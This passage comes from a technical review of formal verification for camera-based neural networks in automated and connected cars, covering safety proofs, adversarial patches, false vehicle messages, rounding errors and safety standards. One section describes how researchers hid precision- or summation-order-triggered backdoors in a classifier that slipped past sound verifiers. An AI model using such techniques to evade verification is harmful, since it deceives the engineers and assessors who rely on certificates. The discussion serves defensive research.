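Rendering both images from the same pose was important. A standard formula for fog reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather came from separate drives, so the viewpoint and traffic also differed.

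#### The steering tolerance

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If the steering is off by a constant angle for T seconds, the heading error grows steadily and the car drifts sideways by

v²T²/(2L) × steering error,

where v is the speed and L = 3.005 metres is the distance between the axles. With T = 1.85 seconds, a drift of 0.668 metres corresponds to 0.84 degrees of steering, or 0.0120 of the full 70 degrees. The test is whether the steering deviation, averaged over all poses along the road, can exceed this tolerance. The worst case may use a different s at every pose.

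The 1.85 seconds is T, a fitted value for how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose it from the steering bias at which laps began to fail on a simulated highway, and reused it on an urban road. They report that every highway verdict stays the same over a 1.7-fold range of T, which includes the roughly 1.5 seconds that human drivers need to react to a surprise.

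#### Proofs and driven laps

They trained two networks for each road, one on clear images only and one on all four conditions. The table leaves out the clear condition, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Road | Training images | Condition | Driven laps | Largest distance from lane centre | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear | Fog | Passed | 0.40 m | Succeeded |
| Highway | Clear | Night | Failed | Left lane | Failed |
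| Highway | Clear | Low sun | Failed | Left lane | Failed |
| Highway | All four | Fog | Passed | 0.11 m | Succeeded |
| Highway | All four | Night | Passed | 0.26 m | Succeeded |
| Highway | All four | Low sun | Passed | 0.16 m | Succeeded |
| Urban | Clear | Fog | Failed | Left lane | Failed |
| Urban | Clear | Night | Failed | Left lane | Failed |
| Urban | Clear | Low sun | Failed | Left lane | Failed |
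| Urban | All four | Fog | Passed | 0.59 m | Failed |
| Urban | All four | Night | Passed | 0.30 m | Failed |
| Urban | All four | Low sun | Passed | 0.67 m | Succeeded |

The proofs and the laps agree in ten of the twelve cases, and no car left its lane when the proof for its network had succeeded. The highway results are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to laps on that road. The urban road is the independent test, and there the proofs and laps agree in four of six cases. One of those four is the low-sun case in the last row, where the car used the whole 0.67-metre margin.

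In the two cases of disagreement, the steering stays within tolerance if s is the same along the whole road, which is how the simulator renders weather. If s varies from pose to pose, the average deviation can reach 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. Ghalan and colleagues found values of s that produce these deviations, so a tighter verifier would not change the outcome. Real fog can be patchy, but it would have to vary in a very particular way to push the steering in the same direction at every pose.

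#### Between the test conditions

On the urban road, the paper's clear-trained network had an average deviation of 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun when the image was fully degraded (s = 1), so checking only the rendered conditions would have passed it. The worst cases were at intermediate values of s, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (s = 0.60).

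The car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. These intermediate peaks can't explain why, although Ghalan and colleagues say they do, because the laps used the fully rendered weather (s = 1), where the average deviation was within tolerance. The laps instead suggest that the criterion can miss a failure. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving at intermediate strengths to future work.

Averaging over the whole road is one likely reason. The verifier checks a pose every 1.6 seconds, 133 in total on the urban road. If the steering were off by ten times the tolerance from one pose to the next, an uncorrected car would drift about 5 metres, but the average over the road would rise by only 7.5% of the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues also tried judging each network by its worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. Averaging over a few seconds at a time would be closer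 to what the drift formula assumes.

The fog result also depends heavily on the fitted constant T, because the tolerance is proportional to 1/T². Reducing T by 1 percent would bring the peak of 1.01 back within tolerance, and with T = 1.5 seconds, the two deviations of 1.18 and 1.21 would also be acceptable. The stability reported for the highway doesn't extend to the urban road.

It is also unclear how well a blend represents moderately bad weather. Real fog hides distant objects before near ones, while a blend fades everything equally. Shadows move as the sun sinks, but in a blend they only darken. A deviation at s = 0.6 is a good reason to test the car on the road in that kind of weather, but it doesn't show that the car would fail there.

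Ghalan and colleagues compare their bound with testing all 10¹³³ combinations of ten disturbance strengths at each of 133 poses. This overstates the bound's advantage, because the criterion is an average to which each pose contributes independently. Running the network on ten images per pose, or 1,330 images in total, is enough to find the worst sampled combination. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between the sampled ones.

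Each of these bounds starts from a particular clear image and covers only that pose, scene and traffic, so it is not global in the sense used so far. If the car drifts half a metre, its camera records images that the verification didn't cover. The calculation also doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane, because it treats the steering error as constant for 1.85 seconds instead of accounting for the feedback between perception, control and the car's motion, as the invariant set does in the cruise-control case.

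### Larger disturbances over all images

The cruise-control certificate holds for every image in its box, but only under faint disturbances. The steering study tests realistic disturbances at a list of scenes. A bound can cover some realistic disturbances for every image in a box. For example, a uniform change in brightness adds the same number to every pixel, which is a linear operation even when the image is unknown, so the coupled-copies calculation could use a single variable in place of the separate pixel changes. If both inputs of the toy network change by the same amount, up to 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 when the inputs change separately.

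Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier VHAGaR does this for classifiers, over the full pixel range. The table shows the confidence above which each disturbance can't change the answer of a digit classifier with 550 neurons. Confidence is given as a percentage of the highest value that any image can produce. The most confident real digit in the dataset reaches about 30 percent of that maximum.

| Disturbance | Confidence threshold |
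|---|---|
| Brightness raised by up to 0.1 | between 15% and 22% |
| Any change to a 3 × 3 patch at the centre | 13% |
| Any change to a patch of up to 9 × 9 | 36% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | between 80% and 81% |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in each direction | 93% |

The certificates for brightness and the small patch cover some real digits. Those for the larger patch, rotation and shifts are correct but apply to no digit in the dataset. For rotation and shifts, a likely cause is that the classifier must also withstand these disturbances on images of random pixels, which it will never receive. Moving such an image by even one position changes almost every value. VHAGaR reached its three-hour limit on contrast, which multiplies two unknowns, even for a network with 20 neurons.

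### Stickers and patches

An attacker who can't alter the camera's data can still alter the scene. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, give the example of a modified traffic sign that misleads a vehicle, and list attacks on vehicle detection and lane recognition. The cruise-control certificate doesn't cover a sticker, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot and δ only allows each pixel to change by a little.

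The method could be adapted to patches because it starts from a separate range of change for each pixel. An engineer could allow the full range inside a patch and none outside it. The certified ε would probably be higher than 0.0568, because a patch can concentrate its changes where the network is most sensitive and large changes make the ReLU limits looser. This is true even though the total change allowed is about the same. In the 24-by-48 image, a 3 × 3 patch contains 27 values that can each change by 255 steps, or 6,885 steps in total, while the existing certificate allows 3,456 values to change by two steps each, or 6,912. The certificate would also have to cover all 1,012 possible positions of the patch.

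A sticker on the car ahead is especially bad for the controller because it stays in view for as long as the rear car follows. It can therefore produce the long, steady overestimate that helps bring the rear car closest to its limit.

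## Between the proof and the road: other vehicles, deployed software and safety cases

The cruise-control proof covers a car that receives no messages and a network that returns one number, computed without rounding. A CAV on a public road differs in all three respects. Its makers would also have to fit the proof into the safety argument that standards and regulators require.

### What a message from the car ahead would change

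In the 2022 case, the speed of the car ahead accounts for 0.535 of the 0.690 by which the distance can deviate from its target. If that car broadcast its speed, the rear car could match it instead of always aiming for 0.4:

u = 0.3617 × (estimated distance − 1.2) − 0.8582 × (own speed − speed of the car ahead).

The table shows the effect this would have in the recalculated model if the message were exact and arrived without delay. The figures are not from a paper.

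| Controller | Car ahead's effect on distance | Car ahead's effect on speed | Tolerable error in the distance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages (2022) | 0.535 | 0.217 | 0.133 |
| Speed matching, same gains | 0.308 | 0.286 | 0.014 |
| Speed matching, distance gain cut to 0.1 | 0.363 | 0.234 | 0.29 |

Speed matching removes the steady offset, but the proof still fails with the old gains because the rear car exceeds its speed limit. When the car ahead jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, the rear car matches the new speed and also tries to recover the lost distance, so its speed reaches about 0.68 before it settles. A series of such jumps pushes its speed higher.

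Cutting the distance gain from 0.3617 to 0.1 reduces the overshoot and more than doubles the tolerable error. Without messages, a car using this lower gain would hit a car ahead driving at 0.2, because the distance would have to fall 1.7 below its target of 1.2 before the rear car slowed down enough. Messages therefore help mainly by letting the controller depend less on the camera.

### Late, lost and false messages

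Many planning methods for connected vehicles assume perfect communication, and those that allow for delay and loss have to be overly conservative, according to Liu, Luo and colleagues in *Waving the Double-Edged Sword* (2023). Qi Zhu co-authored both this paper and the 2022 method.

In the model with the lower gain, each tenth of a second of delay reduces the tolerable distance error by about 0.03. At half a second it is back to 0.13, so the radio no longer helps. Lost messages have a similar effect, because the car has to keep using the last speed it received. Liu and colleagues report that the gap between safety messages can reach several seconds when the channel is congested. (The calculation still lets the car ahead change speed in an instant. With a limit on its acceleration, an old message would be less wrong.)

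The car could return to the 2022 controller when its newest message is too old, but that controller's guarantee holds only if the car is inside its invariant set when it switches. Chen and colleagues describe an energy-saving method that switches between controllers only where their invariant sets overlap. A connected car would need the same rule, so it couldn't use all the freedom that the messages give it.

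False data is more dangerous than delay. If the message overstates the speed of the car ahead by 0.1, the rear car settles 0.86 closer than its target, at a distance of 0.34 instead of 1.2. An error in the broadcast speed has 8.6 times the effect of an equal error in the distance estimate. With a camera error of up to 0.1298, the proof allows a total error of only 0.019 in the two cars' speeds, which even an honest sender might exceed.

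The camera could in principle check the messages. Each distance estimate is within 0.1298 of the truth, so the measured change between two images is within 0.26 of the true change. If the measured change differs by more than 0.26 from the change implied by the reported speeds, something is wrong. However, a false speed off by 0.1 is certain to fail this test only after 5.2 seconds. By then it may have brought the car 0.35 closer, which is more than the proof's margin of 0.16.

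### When cars share what they see

Cars can also exchange what their sensors detect, which is useful when a bus hides a pedestrian from one of them. Liu and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which an attacker reports a pedestrian that doesn't exist to make another car brake hard. They also point out that roadside cameras are easier to attack than cameras on cars because they never move, and that one attack on a roadside unit can mislead several cars at once.

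The effect of shared perception on a proof depends on what the cars send. Suppose car A sends its estimate of the distance to a third car C, and car B adds it to its own estimate of the distance to A. The two error bounds add up, so with the 2022 network, B's estimate of the distance to C would be accurate to within 0.26 at best. A's position and the delay would add further errors.

If both cars measure the same distance, certified bounds are more helpful. The true distance lies within each car's error budget, so it must lie where the two ranges overlap. When the ranges don't overlap, at least one assumption has failed. If at most one of three estimates is false, their median is within the error budget, however wrong the false one is. This works only while the other two cars' assumptions hold, and fog could break all three cars' assumptions at once.

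Many systems instead send features, which are the numbers computed inside one car's network, and a second network in the receiving car combines them with that car's own features. *CP-Guard+* (2025) describes how a malicious car can craft features that make the receiver detect objects that aren't there. A δ of two brightness steps doesn't limit this attacker, who can send any numbers. If the sender is honest but its camera is disturbed, a global bound on the sender's network would limit how far its features can move, and that limit could serve as δ for the receiver's network.

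Existing defences try to identify bad senders. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes ROBOSAC, which combines data from random subsets of the other vehicles and compares each result with what the car's own sensors detect. *CP-Guard+* trains a neural network to recognize malicious features. Neither approach provides a proven limit on the error an undetected attacker can cause.

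No published proof appears to combine a certified global bound on a perception network with communication between vehicles. The closest results address only one of the two.

### Proofs about groups of vehicles

Researchers have verified platoons, which are lines of vehicles that follow each other closely, for at least a decade. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) checks the decisions a vehicle's software makes, using a model checker that explores all possible behaviours of a simplified version of the program. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) uses the proof assistant HOL Light to derive the mathematics of several platoon controllers, including some that use only onboard sensors and some that rely on communication.

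Later work deals with imperfect communication. In *A Simulation Framework with Guaranteed Error Bounds for Safety and Fuel-Efficiency Analysis* (2025), the user specifies which messages get lost, and the method simulates the platoon with a proved bound on the simulation error. The guarantee covers only that pattern of losses, whereas a safety proof has to cover all patterns up to some limit. The paper also cites a platoon controller with proved bounds on the spacing error under stated network conditions, which is closer to what a safety proof needs.

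Control barrier functions offer another way to prove safety. Such a function is positive while the vehicle is safe, and the controller may choose only actions that keep it from becoming negative. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) uses them for a car that follows a human-driven car and receives information from it by radio. It charts the provably safe controller settings and shows how to correct an unsafe controller with minimal changes. *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach For Safe and Efficient Behavior Planning* (2020) considers vehicles that share information and proves that, with a barrier function, vehicles that start in the safe set stay in it despite bounded noise in their motion. Delay weakens such guarantees, and *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (2024) compensates by predicting the current state from old messages,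 which made the robots significantly safer in its experiments.

These proofs treat perception, if they include it at all, as a source of bounded errors. A certified ε could supply part of that bound, though nobody has done this for a connected car. The closest work is on drones. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022) build a perception contract, which limits the perception error, for drones that estimate each other's positions by camera. They find the error limits by sampling different positions, surroundings and weather conditions. Because the error grows with distance, they round the estimates to a grid that gets coarser further out, and then prove that the drones converge to the desired formation. The proof relies on the error limits, which are only as good as the samples.

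*Vision-Based Leader-Follower Formation Control for Cooperative UAVs in GPS-Degraded Environments* (2026) measures how well a drone keeps its position behind a leader in simulation. After GPS fails and the drone relies on its camera, the typical (root-mean-square) deviation rises from 0.25 metres in straight flight to 0.45, and the largest is 0.95. In a test with poor visibility, the figures are 0.58 and 1.20 metres. The largest deviation is about twice the typical one in each case, and a safety proof has to allow for the largest possible deviation, even if the simulation never produced it.

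### The network that runs in the car

The 2022 certificate describes a function of real numbers, but a computer stores each number with limited precision and rounds after every operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits calculates 1000 + 4 − 1000 from left to right as 0, because 1004 rounds to 1000, but it gets 4 if it subtracts first.

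Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Szász and colleagues show that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in the common 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format. The order of additions can also change with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. On parallel hardware, it can vary from one run to the next.

They used this to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. A neuron that calculates a sum like the one above outputs different values in different environments, which switches the harmful behaviour on or off. One such network classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor with a standard library, classified 98.11 percent correctly when it processed ten images at a time but 0.11 percent when it processed them one by one.

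They then ran ten set-ups of well-known verifiers on these networks. All ten missed the backdoor triggered by precision and the hardest of the three triggered by the order of additions. The verifiers were sound in the usual sense, since they correctly bounded the ideal network, but that was not the network that would run.

Rounding adds a term to a car's error budget, making it c + ε + ρ, where ρ is the largest difference between the outputs of the ideal network and the deployed program. In the recalculated cruise-control case, ρ can be at most about 0.003. Ordinary rounding in a network of that size is probably far smaller, because each 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most about 6 in 100 million. The backdoors work by adding numbers of very different sizes, such as 16,777,216 and 1, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce. So I think the backdoors matter most when a carmaker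 buys a network or lets others train it. But even for a trusted network, someone has to calculate ρ before the proof applies to the software.

The verifier's own calculations also have rounding errors. Szász and colleagues describe an older attack that exploits numerical errors in the optimization software some verifiers use, and it fooled three of their ten set-ups. The 2022 method gets its bounds from such software, so its certificates need protection against these errors too.

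### Repairs and what they cost

Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the proof would still cover only the ideal network. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for the deployed program if the program always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. To meet these conditions, the carmaker would have to fix the hardware, the libraries and the number of images per batch, and might lose some of the speed of parallel computing. Any software update that changes the order of the additions would require a new proof.

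If the order of addition can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible result. Szász and colleagues show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always produce the extreme values. They suspect that finding the extremes is NP-hard, and they don't offer a practical verifier.

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order. It represents every number as a whole multiple of a small step such as 1/256, and whole numbers have the same sum in any order as long as the total is not too large to store. Rounding errors remain, but they have a known limit. Suppose the toy network from the earlier sections rounds the output of every neuron to the nearest 1/256. Each hidden neuron is then off by at most 1/512, and the output by at most 3/512, or about 0.006. When two inputs differ by up to 0.1, their outputs can therefore differ by at most 0.2 + 2 × 0.006 = 0.212 instead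 of 0.2.

In a larger network, the weights multiply these errors and each layer adds new ones, so a simple limit on ρ can become as loose as the bounds for the colour-photograph networks. Coarser rounding takes less computation but produces larger errors. An engineer could instead verify the rounded network exactly, but rounding is a step function, and encoding its steps in a MILP takes many more whole-number variables.

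### Detecting, combining and tracking objects

The cruise-control network always has one car to measure, but real driving software first has to find the objects in the image. A detector reports an object only if its score passes a threshold, so two almost identical images can give lists of different lengths. If the car ahead drops off the list, the controller may receive the distance to the next car, or no distance at all. No small ε can bound this jump, for the same reason that a classifier can't be globally robust near the boundary between two answers. A global guarantee for a detector would have to be limited to confident detections, and the safety proof would need another way to handle the rest.

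There are also few benchmarks for testing such methods. In *Benchmarking Formal Verification for Autonomous Driving in the Wild*, Luo, Ma and Han (2023) found hardly any for verifying object detection or segmentation, which labels every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. They proposed new ones, including some with disturbances that affect patches of the image.

Existing tools can fail to verify even a network that only outputs a position. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 234,136 parameters to find the centre of a LEGO road in 112 by 112 pixel images. When they tried to prove its local robustness, two verifiers didn't support the network's operations, one stopped with an error and one returned no result. They found that α,β-CROWN would need changes to handle a network that outputs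 a position.

NNV, the only tool that gave bounds, placed the road's centre between columns 9 and 107 when each pixel of a sample image could change by 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step. For a change of 0.01, the range was the whole image. Adding robustness as a training goal made the network behave better on adversarial examples but didn't improve these bounds. The network had max-pooling layers and a curved output function, which are both hard for verifiers, so a simpler design might have done better.

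Cars also combine cameras with other sensors. If the combination is a fixed weighted average, the error limits combine in the same way. For example, a camera accurate to 0.13 with a weight of 0.7 and a radar accurate to 0.05 with a weight of 0.3 give a result accurate to 0.106. But the weights often change with the situation, and the software must also decide which radar echo belongs to which object in the image. A wrong match can cause a large error even if both sensors are accurate.

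Tracking uses earlier images to smooth the estimates. Smoothing reduces random errors but not a steady bias, which is close to the worst case in the cruise-control proof. It also adds lag. Suppose the software keeps 80 percent of its previous estimate at each step and takes 20 percent from the new image. While the gap shrinks at 0.4 per second, the smoothed distance lags by up to 0.16, which exceeds the error budget of 0.1298. Trackers that predict the motion lag less, but the proof then has to include the prediction and its errors.

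### What the safety standards require

Carmakers justify the safety of an automated vehicle with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The organization's standard UL 4600 lists topics that a driverless product's safety case must address, including machine learning validation. It doesn't prescribe a technology or set acceptable risk levels, and UL states that it contains no pass/fail criteria for safety. UL Standards & Engagement's catalogue description, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, calls the standard's requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

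The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for different causes of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken but a system's specification or performance is inadequate, such as when a network misjudges distances in low sun. The standard gives guidance on design, verification and validation, and on what to do once vehicles are in use.

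ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, including the deliberate attacks against which the certificate is most useful, so a certified ε belongs in an ISO 21448 argument only as a limit on the effect of sensor noise. UL 4600 does require the safety case to address security but leaves out the details.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), specifically addresses AI components. ISO explains in the introduction that it can't give detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because applications vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The document instead describes how to build an assurance argument for each project. Its chapters cover the definition of the input space, the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets, and regular re-evaluation while the vehicles are in use. The scope includes the effects of AI outside the vehicle,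 such as a roadside unit that detects objects, but not how to develop that unit. A carmaker that relies on shared perception therefore has to consider the errors of equipment it didn't build. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### The rules adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, credible test environments, continuous monitoring of vehicles in use and onboard data recording. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

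The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that each country then implements the rules through its own regulatory process. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but an official told AFP they would take effect in January 2027.

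Like UL 4600, the new rules rely more on argument than on fixed tests. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts depend more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as the means of validation. A formal proof would therefore most likely be used as supporting evidence in the safety case, alongside the tests.

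### A certified bound as evidence

Such evidence is useful partly because tests would need so much driving. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that, for a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, it would take about 6.62 billion kilometres of test driving to show with statistical significance that a vehicle does better. They present their steering bounds as a complement to simulation and a possible part of a safety case.

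In the cruise-control example, the certificate would support only the limit of 0.0568 on the perturbation error. The claim that the car stays safe also depends on the accuracy error, the vehicle model, the speed of the car ahead and the software. Each of these needs its own evidence, and some need checking for as long as the car is on the road.

| Assumption in the proof | How to check it in service |
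|---|---|
| Every image lies in the input domain | Compare each pixel value with its limits, which is exact and quick |
| No pixel value changes by more than δ | No direct check, since the car never sees the undisturbed image |
| The accuracy error is at most 0.0730 | Compare estimates with a better sensor, at least on some vehicles |
| The vehicle model is off by at most 0.0005 per step | Compare predicted and measured motion on test vehicles |
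| The car ahead drives between 0.2 and 0.6 | Use its messages, or changes in the estimated distance |
| The software computes the certified function | Check that the weights, libraries and arithmetic settings are unchanged |

The limit on δ is the hardest to monitor. A check for unusual images might notice heavy noise, but a change of two brightness steps is almost invisible, and an attacker's change of five may also go unnoticed. The safety case would have to argue from the car's design that nobody can alter the camera's data by more than δ, or at all. If it can show that no alteration is possible, the certificate only needs to cover sensor noise.

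A car can't check its vehicle model with its own camera, because the camera's error budget is about 260 times the model error permitted per step. Test vehicles with more accurate sensors could check it, but their results would be weak evidence about a customer's car with worn tyres or a heavy load.

A monitor that detects a violation also has to trigger a response, such as handing over to another sensor or slowing down. The proof doesn't cover what happens next, because its assumptions no longer hold. In the cruise-control case, braking can violate a safety condition, since falling too far behind counts as unsafe. A safety case could reasonably treat a large gap as the lesser danger, but it would have to include that reasoning and a separate analysis of the fallback.

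An independent assessor can recheck a certificate without driving the car, but needs the network's design and trained weights, which a supplier may want to keep secret. The assessor also has to trust the verifier. ISO/PAS 8800 has a chapter on confidence in the software tools that developers use. Given the results of Szász and colleagues, a verifier's reputation for soundness is not enough, and the assessor would have to know whether its bounds apply to the program in the car or only to the ideal network.
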